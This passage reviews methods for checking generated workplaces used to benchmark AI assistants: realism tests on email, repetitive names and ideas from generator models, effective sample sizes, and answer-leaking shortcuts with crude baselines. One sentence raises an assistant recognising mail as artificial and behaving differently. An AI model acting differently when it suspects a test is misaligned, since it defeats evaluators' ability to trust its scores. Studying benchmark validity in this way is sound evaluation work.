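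It is uncertain whether these results apply to colleagues. Zhou et al. warn that each setting needs its own comparison with people. Co-workers have less reason than customers to explain what they want, because they expect the other person to know the background. They also reply late, answer half the question or refer it to someone else. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company of 11 cooperating agents with separate permissions, and lists informal communication norms and incomplete records among the things it leaves out.

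Simulated colleagues who always reply at once with complete answers would probably make assistants look better than they are, while colleagues who never reply make them look worse. Developers could limit each colleague to what the hidden record shows that person knows, and base reply times on the calendar. They would still need real employees to play the colleagues in a sample of tasks, to check whether the assistants rank in the same order as they do with simulated colleagues.

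## Checking that the workplace resembles a real one

A generated mailbox can be realistic in one respect but not another, so researchers have to decide which kind of realism to check for. For example, the dates and causes of events may be perfectly consistent across emails, while every employee writes three polite paragraphs and replies within the hour.

### Kinds of realism

Sutradhar and colleagues, who built the email generator WinSyn, distinguish several kinds.

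| Kind | What should match a real office | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Events have causes, and later documents either agree with earlier ones or explain the change | A team reverses a decision and nobody mentions why |
| Statistical | Lengths of messages and sentences, reply times, and the mix of personalities, styles and moods | Every email is about 250 words long |
| Pragmatic | What people mean beyond their literal words, including when they don't answer | Employees spell out every promise in full |
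| Survival of traces | Some exchanges leave a record and others don't | Every conversation has a written record |

Pragmatic realism is the hardest kind to picture. Suppose a manager emails four people to propose that Ben collect the sales figures by Thursday, and Ben replies to everyone with "sounds good". His reply accepts the job and the deadline and ends the discussion, though it mentions none of this. An assistant working for Ben should add the figures to the list of outstanding work. If the generator model has Ben write "I confirm that I will collect the sales figures by Thursday", the assistant can read the commitment directly instead of inferring it. Silence can carry meaning too. Sutradhar and colleagues point out that rejected options, abandoned threads and unanswered emails show which paths a team did not take.

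An office archive is a biased sample of what happened because it keeps emails but not corridor conversations. A realistic archive should therefore contain signs of unrecorded talk, such as an email that begins "as we discussed". OrgForge, Flynt's company simulator, reproduces part of this effect. Flynt estimates that about 70% of the decisions its simulated employees make in video meetings never reach a wiki page or ticket. But OrgForge saves transcripts of those meetings, so an assistant can still look the decisions up. In a company that doesn't record its meetings, those decisions would exist only in people's memories.

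WinSyn focuses on causal realism and does not explicitly account for statistical or pragmatic realism. Sutradhar and colleagues have not measured how closely their emails resemble real ones, and they left out company jargon, company culture and contact with outsiders.

In WinSyn's Stripe dataset, 22 employees work on a project for 117 days and produce 127 emails, about one a day for the whole team. The other three datasets average 1.4 to 1.6 a day. By Klimt and Yang's count, the average mailbox in the raw Enron collection holds about 3,900 messages, though these cover a longer period and much more than one project. WinSyn's emails are closer to a project's main correspondence than to the full contents of its employees' inboxes.

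### How a prompt produces unnatural emails

Some unrealistic prose comes directly from the instructions. In PROBE, the benchmark of hidden workplace problems, Pasternak and colleagues use a prompt that requires each evidence email to be a "substantial" message of 200 to 400 words. The prompt doesn't tie this range to measurements of office mail. It also requires full headers, a greeting, a sign-off, real names from the manager's contacts and specific details that reveal the problem.

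In the valuation case, where an analytics firm sends a file that the manager can't open, a real message from the firm might read "Extract attached, shout if any problems". The only clue to the problem would be the attachment's file type. Three days later, the manager might email IT to ask "Any news on this?" Both emails are good evidence in context, but neither meets the prompt's requirements. The generator model has to write a longer message that explains the situation, so the assistant practises reading explanations but gets little practice at interpreting hints.

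This could make the test easier, because explicit evidence is easier to understand, or harder, because longer documents take more reading. PROBE's documents also seem to be longer than the prompts specify. The token count of an average test averages out to about 1,360 tokens per document, or roughly 1,000 English words, but the longest range in the prompts for distractors, which make up nearly all the documents, is 400 to 800 words. The token count may include other material, and a later prompt adds detail to the distractors, which would lengthen them. Anyone checking such a dataset should measure the finished files rather than rely on the prompts.

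Language models are known to struggle with writing short messages, as Zhou and colleagues found with their simulated customers. Separately from realism, uniform or unusual lengths can also reveal which documents matter.

### Comparing the mail with a real collection

The most direct check is to measure the same properties in generated and real mail, such as words per message, time before a reply, number of recipients, and the shares of messages that have no greeting or never get an answer. The researcher should first remove quoted text and automatic notices, since a one-word reply can include pages of earlier messages.

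Comparing average lengths can hide large differences between real and generated emails. Ten emails of 200 words have the same average as nine of 20 words and one of 1,820. A better method is to calculate, for every length, the share of real messages and the share of generated messages at or below it, and then find the largest gap between the two shares. If half of the real messages had 60 words or fewer but only 2% of the generated ones did, the gap at 60 words would be 0.48. The largest gap is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

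The Enron collection is public, so it is an obvious standard for comparison. *EmailBench* starts from Enron, but it still needs to be compared with the real mail because it uses generated messages. The paper describes four stages of adaptation. The researchers extracted recurring themes from the real mail, such as energy trading and regulatory filings, along with working relationships and patterns of communication. They then generated 65 new messages, added calendar events, contacts and tasks, and linked these to each other. They made two meetings overlap to give the assistant a conflict to find.

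All 65 messages are invented. The benchmark keeps subjects, relationships, and some real names, job titles and email addresses from Enron, including those of Vince Kaminski, whose mailbox the assistant manages. It does not keep the text, so the real lengths, typing errors, tone and reply times are lost. The paper's comparison with other benchmarks lists its own corpus as "Adapted" and several others as "Synthetic", which could lead readers to expect more real mail than the corpus contains. Another complication is that invented messages are attributed to real people who did not write them.

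The mailbox is far from realistic. For example, a formula marks every third message as unread. Real people tend to open mail from their boss and ignore newsletters, so their unread messages partly reflect their priorities. One of EmailBench's tasks is to calculate the percentage of unread messages from each sender and list the senders above 50%. An assistant can do the arithmetic, but the percentages don't reflect how Kaminski treats anyone's mail.

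The Enron emails are also an imperfect standard. They date from before most offices used chat, which has probably taken over many short exchanges. Some messages have been deleted from the circulating version, so a generator that matched its reply rate exactly would leave too many messages unanswered. Comparing with several companies would help, but researchers seldom have data from that many.

When no suitable company is available, researchers can compare a generator's output with published statistics. Gruenbaum and colleagues scored the shared records of 23 generated companies against targets from published sources and from the operational data of their own firm, Eon. The average score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 as they used the scorecard to revise the generator. The increase therefore shows mainly that the generator now meets the targets they chose, not that those targets were the right ones.

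A simulated workplace could match a real one on every property measured separately and still be very different from it. For example, randomly swapping the text of messages in a real mailbox would leave the overall mix of lengths, greetings and punctuation unchanged, but a question about an invoice might now get a reply about a birthday cake.

### Asking people who do the job

Practitioners can notice such nonsense, as well as subtler mistakes that no standard measurement covers. The best-documented reviews by practitioners involve customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their customers, orders and support cases. In *CRMArena*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) generated the records of a fictional shoe company and loaded them into Salesforce, a widely used CRM product. They report that 90% of domain experts rated the result "Realistic" or better.

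The simulated companies in the follow-up study received lower realism ratings. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) built one company that sells to businesses and another that sells to consumers. They recruited sales professionals who used Salesforce several times a day, and the paper lists ten participants for each company. In each one-hour session, participants spent five minutes looking around, 45 minutes attempting five tasks, and ten minutes rating the realism and giving reasons.

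The rating scale had five levels, from "Very Unrealistic" to "Very Realistic", and an option for people who didn't know the type of record. "Realistic" meant that the records were mostly realistic and matched typical ones, with minor issues, and "Very Realistic" meant that they felt entirely authentic. The paper reports that 66.7% of experts rated the first company as realistic or better, and 62.3% gave the second company such a rating.

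A figure of 62.3% cannot be a share of ten people, since each person accounts for 10%. The smallest number of ratings that gives this figure is 53, with 33 favourable. The percentages are therefore probably shares of ratings, with several from each participant, perhaps one for each type of record. Ratings from the same person tend to agree, so 53 such ratings are weaker evidence than 53 independent opinions. If the sample is treated as ten experts, the standard error of a 65% share is about 15 percentage points.

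The fall from 90% to about 65% is hard to interpret because it could reflect less realistic data, a different group of experts or a different kind of work. In the second study, about a third of the ratings fell short of "realistic", even though the raters had only an hour to find faults. The raters' written reasons would be more useful to a developer than the percentages.

The participants also had no real company to compare with the generated one, so they had to rely on their memory of systems from work. A stricter study would mix real and generated email threads, hide which was which, and have practitioners sort them and explain their choices. It could also cover pragmatics by asking what each person in a thread had agreed to do and whether a colleague would really have phrased it that way.

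Practitioners are poor at checking totals and long histories. Someone who reads 20 threads can tell that one of them sounds stiff, but not that the company has only a tenth as many unanswered emails as it should. Practitioners also know only their own type of workplace, so a sales manager's approval is little evidence that simulated email from a hospital or a warehouse would be convincing.

### Training a classifier to tell real from generated

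Researchers can look for differences nobody thought to measure by using a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories. They collect equal numbers of real and generated emails, train the classifier on most of them with the correct labels, and have it label the rest. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, it should be right about half the time.

If a classifier guesses at random on n test emails, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.035 for 200 emails. An accuracy of 0.57, or 114 correct labels, is about two standard errors above chance, and random guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. So 0.57 is good evidence of a difference, although the difference may be small.

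| Test emails | Standard error | Accuracy two standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| 20,000 | 0.0035 | 0.507 |

A report of the test should give both the classifier's accuracy and the number of emails, since "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was small. An accuracy of 0.60 on 50 emails is still compatible with guessing, whereas with 20,000 emails even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

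The calculation assumes that emails are independent. Messages in one thread share names and subjects, so each thread should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier can recognise test emails from threads it was trained on.

The two sets must also match in everything except their origin. A classifier could separate Enron's mail from that of WinSyn's software projects with a score close to 1.00 using only gas prices and dates from 2001. A fairer test would use generated mail about the same events as the real mail, with the same date range and formatting. The researcher should then check which features the classifier relied on. If these are greetings and message lengths, the developer can correct them in the generated mail, retrain the classifier and see which differences remain.

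Low accuracy may mean that the classifier is too weak to detect the differences. Gruenbaum and colleagues cite research on a common version of the test that uses a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. It detects almost none of the links between the columns of a table, so data can pass even after someone has shuffled each column separately. For email, a linear classifier might accept a mailbox in which interns take weeks to answer the chief executive but answer spam within minutes, because the overall spread of reply times is correct. A classifier built from many small decision trees does not have this weakness.

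For the same reason, researchers should test whole threads and mailboxes as well as single messages. Each email in a thread may look real on its own even if the thread as a whole does not, for example because it ends with every participant confirming what they agreed.

Gruenbaum and colleagues also ran a detector on their generated records, without a matching real company to train it on. It flagged 55.2% of the records as synthetic at first, and none after revisions guided by its findings. The final result therefore shows that they had removed the signs this detector could find. A new detector, ideally from another team, would be a fairer test.

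High accuracy in telling real mail from generated mail doesn't show whether the difference matters. The two might differ only in their use of commas, which would hardly affect how an assistant finds a late report. Even that difference could matter, though, if it led the assistant to recognise the mail as artificial and behave differently.

### Counting what happens in the company

A much easier check is to count events and ask whether a real company could have produced them. Flynt published the totals from a 60-day run of OrgForge, in which a simulated software company starts with 41 employees.

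| Item | Count in 60 days | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat threads | 3,158 | 53 a day |
| Detected knowledge gaps | 2,106 | 35 a day |
| Questions to colleagues | 1,465 | 24 a day |
| Emails | 552 | 9 a day |
| Wiki pages | 474 | 8 a day |
| Code changes sent for review | 53 | Fewer than 1 a day |
| Incidents | 11 | 1 every 5 or 6 days |
| Flagged blockers | 1 | 1 in the whole run |

Some of these figures are believable. There are 1.3 chat threads per employee per day, and a company that relies on chat might well send few emails. The number of wiki pages is less believable, because the employees write nine for every code change and most software companies would expect more code changes than pages.

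The strangest figure is the 2,106 detected knowledge gaps, slightly more than the 2,060 recorded sessions of concentrated work. OrgForge records a gap when an incident resembles the expertise of someone who has left, when a reviewer doubts that a colleague knows the subject of a code change, or when the author of a page admits to writing outside their own expertise. The same gap can be detected many times, so there may be fewer than 2,106 different gaps. Either the employees constantly work on subjects they don't know well, or the detector is too sensitive.

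OrgForge's simulated company has only one flagged blocker. People in real offices often wait for a file, an answer or an approval, and the 1,465 questions suggest that OrgForge's employees do too, but almost none of this waiting is recorded as blocked work. To test a proactive assistant on OrgForge, a researcher would have to find stalled work under other labels or add some.

Counting can also expose inconsistencies. The breakdown of events lists five departures, but the description of the company has only four during the run. It mentions a fifth from long before the run, which Flynt says did not produce a departure event. Flynt also gives a rate of about 15% for customer emails that nobody acts on. The log has six of these, so the rate fits only if customers sent about 40 emails. Customers and suppliers together sent 277, and the published totals don't separate the two groups.

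### The constants behind the behaviour

Many of OrgForge's events depend on formulas with constants that Flynt chose. The formula for stress is a good example. Each employee has a stress level, which other parts of the system treat as a score out of 100. At the end of each day, the program updates it:

new stress = max(0, old stress − 3) + stress received from key colleagues

A key colleague passes on stress only when their own level is above 65. The amount that each contact receives is:

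0.25 × (colleague's stress − 65) × contact's share of the colleague's relationships

Suppose Ana, a key colleague, has a stress level of 85 and Ben has a level of 50. Ben accounts for 10% of the total strength of Ana's working relationships. Ana passes on 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, of which Ben receives 0.5, so his level the next day is 50 − 3 + 0.5 = 47.5. His level would rise only if he accounted for more than 60% of the total strength of Ana's relationships, so one stressed colleague usually slows everybody else's recovery rather than raising their stress.

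The program picks key colleagues by their betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. Anyone with at least twice the median value qualifies. At the start of a run, this rule may select everyone. Every pair of people has some connection, and the strongest links between departments run through the department heads. If stronger links count as shorter, as they do when OrgForge chooses whom to escalate a problem to, ordinary employees lie on no shortest paths between others. The median and the threshold are then both zero, so everyone qualifies. The published formula makes no exception for this case, though the software may.

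These numbers also affect the documents. When an employee's stress is above 80, the prompt for their messages describes them as "visibly stressed and terse", and the program gives them less work. If stress falls by 3 points a day and nothing adds to it, someone at 95 stops being terse after five days. At 1 point a day, it would take 15 days, and the archive could contain three times as many terse messages from that person.

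The generator model's writing also affects stress levels. A program scores the mood of chat messages, and negative messages can raise stress by up to 5 points while positive ones can lower it by up to 5. (This conflicts with Flynt's statement that no change in the simulation's state depends on prose.) If the generator model's messages are more cheerful than those of real employees, they will lower stress, and lower stress leads to prompts for relaxed messages. This loop could make the whole company calmer than its circumstances justify.

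Flynt gives no source for the constants and describes no attempt to fit them to a real organisation. The formula for morale suggests that they need fitting, because it can make the program wait longer to cheer people up than most real managers would. Morale falls by 2% on any day that ends with an open incident and otherwise recovers quickly. The program first allows an event to cheer people up when morale reaches 0.6, and falling that far from the maximum would take 26 days in a row that end with an open incident.

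Flynt suggests that researchers could use the simulator to study how stress spreads through organisations. Without calibration, they would mostly be studying Flynt's assumptions. For testing assistants, the constants need not be exact, but developers should know whether they affect the assistants' scores or ranking. They could find out by running the same company with each constant halved and doubled. If the scores or ranking change, the next step would be to fit the constants to staff surveys and incident records from a real company.

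## Checking that the generated workplaces differ from one another

A simulated office can look convincing on its own and still be nearly identical to another, so developers also need to compare the offices with each other.

### Why the same prompt gives similar offices

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word at random according to a set of probabilities, so a word with a probability of 60% is still picked most of the time. The model also generates each workplace from its prompt alone, so it has no way to avoid the names it gave managers in earlier workplaces.

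Later training seems to strengthen these favourites. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer familiar text, according to research reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026).

The names and details that models often repeat may be uncommon in real writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models and short prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. About half featured a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

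Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Of the 78,958 stories used after its initial training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. These words appeared in 3.0% of the stories from the stage where the model imitates examples and 10.9% of those from the reinforcement learning stage, where it learns from rewards. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training the model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content gave these harmless stories an outsized influence, but they did not test this.

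Prompts for workplaces contain much more detail than "Write a story", so their results should repeat less. But a developer can't predict which details a generator model will overuse by considering how common they are in real offices, and has to look for repetition in the output.

### Default names and default people

Models also overuse certain names for professionals. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each model version 30 prompts asking for short biographies of fictional experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 6%, or about two answers.

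A fall like this doesn't prove that the names have become more varied, because another name can become the new favourite. The name Elena Vasquez had itself replaced an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez. Some common names also tend to appear together. When the prompt called for a pair of experts, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers, so a generator could give unrelated companies the same team.

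The invented people are alike in other ways. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes personas that five models wrote from answers to personality tests. Their average ages ranged from 28 to 32, and most lived in large US cities. Two models produced more women, two produced more men, and GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary. These models are old and newer ones may produce different personas, but a benchmark built on personas like these would contain few people near retirement and few offices outside the United States.

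*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated opinions became more skewed as a model wrote more of the persona. Democrats won every state in a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that used one type of model-written persona.

PROBE avoids part of this by starting from LinkedIn profiles, but its generator model still invents the manager's colleagues, clients and suppliers.

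### The sample problem in PROBE's prompt

PROBE's bottleneck prompt includes a sample answer with both a plot and names that the model could copy. In it, a product review with "Sarah Chen" is held up because five numbered tickets lack estimates due from "Michael Park's team". Brzozowski and Chung cite an observation that Claude has repeatedly used the stock name Sarah Chen in professional examples.

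The prompt requires real names from the manager's list of contacts, so the names in the sample may rarely appear in the finished tests. The plot is more likely to carry over, because models tend to imitate examples. The valuation case closely resembles the sample: a review is due on Monday, a document for it depends on input from another team, and a numbered ticket is still open. One published case can't show that the model copied the sample, especially since this kind of problem is common in real offices. Anyone with the full dataset could count how many of the 1,000 problems combine an upcoming review, a late contribution and a numbered ticket.

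The prompt that Pasternak and colleagues print for generating several problems at once has no sample plot, but it requires variety only among the problems of one persona. None of the printed prompts calls for comparing a new problem with those of the other 234 personas, so each persona could have a varied set of problems that closely resembles every other persona's set.

### Counting repeated names and phrases

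The simplest measure of repetition is the chance that two people picked at random from the dataset share a name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculate it as:

chance of a match = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of people and cᵢ is the number who have name i. Suppose ten generated companies each have one finance director. Four are called Sarah Chen, two are called Michael Park, and the other four have unique names. The chance of a match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.16.

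Some names should repeat, since real people share names. A developer could compare how often they repeat with staff lists or birth registers for the same country. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' French stories, for instance, 16.6% of characters were called Leo. Leo was also the most popular name in the French birth register, but it accounted for only 0.7% of births.

A similar count for phrases, commonly Distinct-2, divides the number of different pairs of adjacent words by the total number of pairs, so a low score means repetitive wording. Names and wording need separate checks. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried seven ways of changing how a model names its characters. Some made the names far more varied, but none changed Distinct-2 by more than 0.008.

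### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Counting words can't show that two emails describe the same crisis in different words. To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is usually between 0, for unrelated texts, and 1, for identical ones.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to more than 70 models, generating 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. For the 25 models it covers in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

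These figures may be less alarming than they look next to the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8.

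This criticism weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it, because pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the central comparison in 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. They had no human answers for comparison, and people may well favor the same metaphor.

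A developer of simulated workplaces needs the same kind of baseline. A similarity of 0.75 between two PROBE problems is hard to interpret until someone has measured the similarity between problems that a human reader considers different.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score turns a table of similarities into an effective number of different documents. For n documents, the researcher writes the similarity of every pair in an n × n matrix, with 1 for each document compared with itself, and divides the matrix by n. The eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and show how the documents spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

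Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose two of three documents are identical and the third has nothing in common with them. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the entropy is 0.637, and the score is 1.89. The score is slightly below 2, the number of distinct documents, because one of them makes up two thirds of the collection.

| Three documents | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
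| Two identical, the third unrelated | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.89 |
| Three different ideas, every pair at 0.7 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.89 |
| Two identical, the third at 0.7 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | 1.47 |
| All unrelated | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |

When the embeddings of three different ideas are as similar as those of answers to one request usually are, the set gets the same Vendi score as one that contains an exact duplicate. An embedding-based Vendi score is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a generator on the same kind of document, but its absolute value is easy to misread.

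### How many independent tests a benchmark contains

Sameness also makes scores less certain than they look. PROBE has 1,000 tests but only 235 personas, an average of 4.26 tests each. Tests about one person share a company, colleagues and a job, so an assistant that does well on one of them is likely to do well on the others. The standard correction for this is:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

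In this formula, n is the number of tests, m is the number per persona, and ρ is the correlation between scores on tests that share a persona. If we assume ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 3.26 × 0.3), or about 506.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | 95% margin of error for a score of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±0.030 |
| 0.1 | 754 | ±0.035 |
| 0.3 | 506 | ±0.043 |
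| 0.6 | 339 | ±0.052 |
| 1 | 235 | ±0.063 |

The margins are calculated assuming that each test is either passed or failed and that every persona has the same number of tests. Anyone with the individual test scores could calculate the correlation instead of assuming it. The margin for a difference between two models is usually smaller, because both models take the same tests and much of the chance variation affects both scores in the same way.

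Similarity between personas could matter more. Pasternak and colleagues sort PROBE's problems into six categories, including pending deliverables and reviews, training gaps, and communication breakdowns. If the categories were equally large, each would contain about 167 tests, and a correlation of only 0.05 within categories would reduce the effective sample to about 108. This reduction applies to conclusions about office problems in general, because the six categories are then a sample of a larger set, but not to conclusions about these six categories alone.

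AutoBuddy-Bench has a simpler limit, because all 44 employees in the main test by Chen and colleagues work for the same generated company. The standard deviation of a model's overall score across its three runs was at most 0.059, but this measures only how much scores vary by chance within that company, not how much they would change in a company with different products, rules and record-keeping.

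Adding tasks from the same company would not reduce the error that comes from testing on only one company. If an assistant's true score varied between companies with a standard deviation of 0.05, its score at one company would estimate its average across companies with a standard error of at least 0.05, even with a million tasks. Testing on ten companies would reduce this part of the error to 0.016. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 by only 0.018 on AutoBuddy-Bench, so a different company could easily have reversed their order.

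Chen and colleagues' generator starts from a short description of a company, so it could produce more companies. OfficeTown's 23 organisations are already enough for a rough estimate of how scores vary between organisations.

### What makes the output more varied

Adding an instruction to be original is the easiest remedy for repetition, but the evidence for it is poor, and other methods have worked better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and found that telling a model to avoid clichéd names made repetition slightly worse in 13 of the models, though the average change could be due to chance.

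| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | English characters with a real first name |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer model that checks names against a running count | 1.0% | 38% |
| Several sets of names, with frequent names rejected | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban mostly replaced overused names with other overused names, many of them invented. Llama 3.3 rarely named its characters until it received a ban, and then called 78 of them Zorvath. The last two methods prevent new favourites from building up by keeping track of the names used so far. The last method does better partly because it gave many more characters a surname, and two people called Elena with different surnames don't count as a match. When only first names are compared, the last two methods are almost equal, at about 1.1% and 1.0%.

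An easier option for a workplace generator is to have a program draw each employee's name from a birth register before the model writes anything, so the model never has to choose one.

The same approach works for other attributes. A program could randomly choose the industry, the size of the company, the employee's age and the cause of the problem, and put the results in the prompt. One prompt might specify a regional hospital with 900 staff, a rota manager aged 58, and a problem caused by a shared file containing last month's figures. The program can take the frequency of each value from labour statistics, which avoids the excess of young Americans in model-written personas. But it must choose related attributes, such as age and job, jointly, or it will produce implausible combinations such as a chief surgeon aged 22.

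Some indirect evidence suggests that supplying ingredients makes the results more varied. Most of the prompts in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' experiment included five pictures or words to build the story around. Without them, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.27 to 0.31, whatever method the model used for names. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for simulated workplaces.

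Enlarging the pool to 1,000 personas and using each one once would remove the correlation between tests that share a persona, but it may do less to make the content more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which detailed personas did not by themselves make a model's vocabulary more varied, and a pool that a model has written will have the biases described above.

OrgForge is designed to vary the writing within one company. Each employee has a persona that includes a style, a social role and typing quirks. Before the model writes a message, a program turns the persona, the employee's stress level and the situation into instructions about tone. The instructions mention personal interests only in casual chats and bad habits only in tense exchanges. Customers and suppliers get their own instructions, with a mood that depends on how they feel about the company.

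Flynt says that this prevents everybody from sounding the same, but the published evaluation measures only whether documents agree with the facts. The mood instructions could even add repetition. Every employee with a stress level below 60 is described as "relaxed and present", so most of the company may get the same description on a quiet day. A direct test would be to generate each message with and without the instructions, and check whether readers or a classifier can tell the employees apart.

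Developers can also use several generator models, which would show whether the choice of generator affects scores. Mixing models should make the names more varied, since Claude, Gemini and GPT default to different ones. It's less clear that mixing would make the ideas more varied. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may not, because different models gave such similar answers. But the similarity they measured ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is close to the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The four models that Hamilton and Mimno studied all wrote about the same lighthouse, which is stronger evidence that mixing has limits.

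### Different words for the same work

Most of these remedies change the setting, but that doesn't always change the work. Suppose a generator moves the valuation case to a hospital. The valuation report becomes a staff rota, the analytics firm becomes a payroll supplier, and every name changes. The assistant still has to find a file in the wrong format and an unanswered IT ticket, then escalate the ticket. The two tests would look very different by word counts, although the second adds little to the first.

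Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap between measured variety and variety of ideas. They reworded a request for a metaphor in five ways. The most effective wording introduced the model as a poet known for startling images. For the average model, it raised effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

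To measure variety in the work, a developer can label each test with what is blocked, why, how many documents the assistant must combine, and what kind of action solves the problem. The developer can then calculate the effective number of kinds, which is the exponential of the entropy of the labels' shares. This would be easy to do for PROBE's correct answers because its actions already have category labels. If escalation were the correct action in half the tests and five other categories shared the rest equally, the six categories would have an effective number of about 4.5.

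By this standard, PROBE and AutoBuddy-Bench have opposite weaknesses. PROBE has hundreds of settings, but every test ends with the assistant choosing one action from a list. AutoBuddy-Bench has work that ranges from reviewing documents to correcting invoices and diagnosing failed computing jobs, but all of it is set in a single company.

Another check is to compare models' scores across tests. If the same models pass and fail two tests every time, the second test adds little information about how the models differ, however different the workplaces look. This check needs results from many models, because with only three or four, unrelated tests will often match by chance.

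## Checking that a task is solvable, but not by a shortcut

A score is misleading if an assistant can pass a task without the intended skill, or if a skilled assistant can't pass it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the requirement that an assistant should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Seven of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined broke this rule in some way. Generated workplaces are especially at risk because a language model writes both the clues and the wrong answers, often before any person has tried the task.

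### How generation leaks answers

The program that generates a workplace usually has separate instructions for writing evidence and distractors. Any consistent difference between these instructions can leave a shortcut in the finished documents.

PROBE, the benchmark of hidden workplace problems, is a useful illustration because Pasternak and colleagues printed their prompts. The email prompts differ in at least four ways:

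| Feature | Evidence emails | Distractor emails | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 200–400 words | 150–300 words | Pick the longest emails |
| Headers | From, To, CC, Subject, Date | From, To, Subject, Date | Pick emails with a CC line |
| Contacts listed in the prompt | The first seven | All of them | Ignore emails that involve only the other contacts |
| Content | Evidence of one problem | No evidence of any problem | Pick any email that mentions trouble |

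Suppose a test contained only emails, four of them evidence and 75 distractors, and the generator model spread the lengths of each kind evenly over its range. Half of the evidence emails, but no distractors, would then be longer than 300 words. A program that returned every email over 300 words would find two of the four evidence emails and no distractors, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5 had the best search score in PROBE's published results, an F1 of 0.65.

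The rule would soon fail if the generator model were careless about length, because distractors far outnumber evidence.

| Distractors longer than 300 words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

This calculation is a reason to test PROBE for a length shortcut, but not proof that one exists, because the later prompt that adds detail to the distractors may also lengthen them. Anyone with the dataset could check by counting words.

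The list of actions can also leak the answer. In the valuation case, where a manager's report is stuck because of a file in the wrong format, four of the 26 actions deal with something overdue or unanswered. The correct one escalates the IT ticket, and the other three chase the finance team, the operations team and a client liaison. Those three may be solutions to the manager's other problems, which do not appear in this test, because PROBE's action prompt can take several of a person's problems at once and requires one solution for each. An assistant that saw only the list could guess among the four and be right a quarter of the time.

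Such a guess would earn few marks in PROBE because the assistant must also supply details such as the ticket number. Requiring details that appear only in the documents is a good safeguard against guessing.

### Simple baselines

A baseline in this context is a deliberately crude method of taking the test. If it scores well, the test rewards something other than the intended skill. These baselines would suit a test like PROBE:

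| Baseline | Method | Score to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Choose an action without seeing any documents | About 4% correct, from choosing at random among 25 actions |
| Length only | Return the four longest documents | F1 of 0.05, from returning four documents at random |
| Keyword search | Return documents with words such as "overdue", "pending" or "no response" | F1 of 0.10, from returning every document |
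| Only problem | Have a model read each document separately and return those in which something has gone wrong | The full assistant's score |
| Do nothing | Submit an empty answer or leave the workplace unchanged | Zero |

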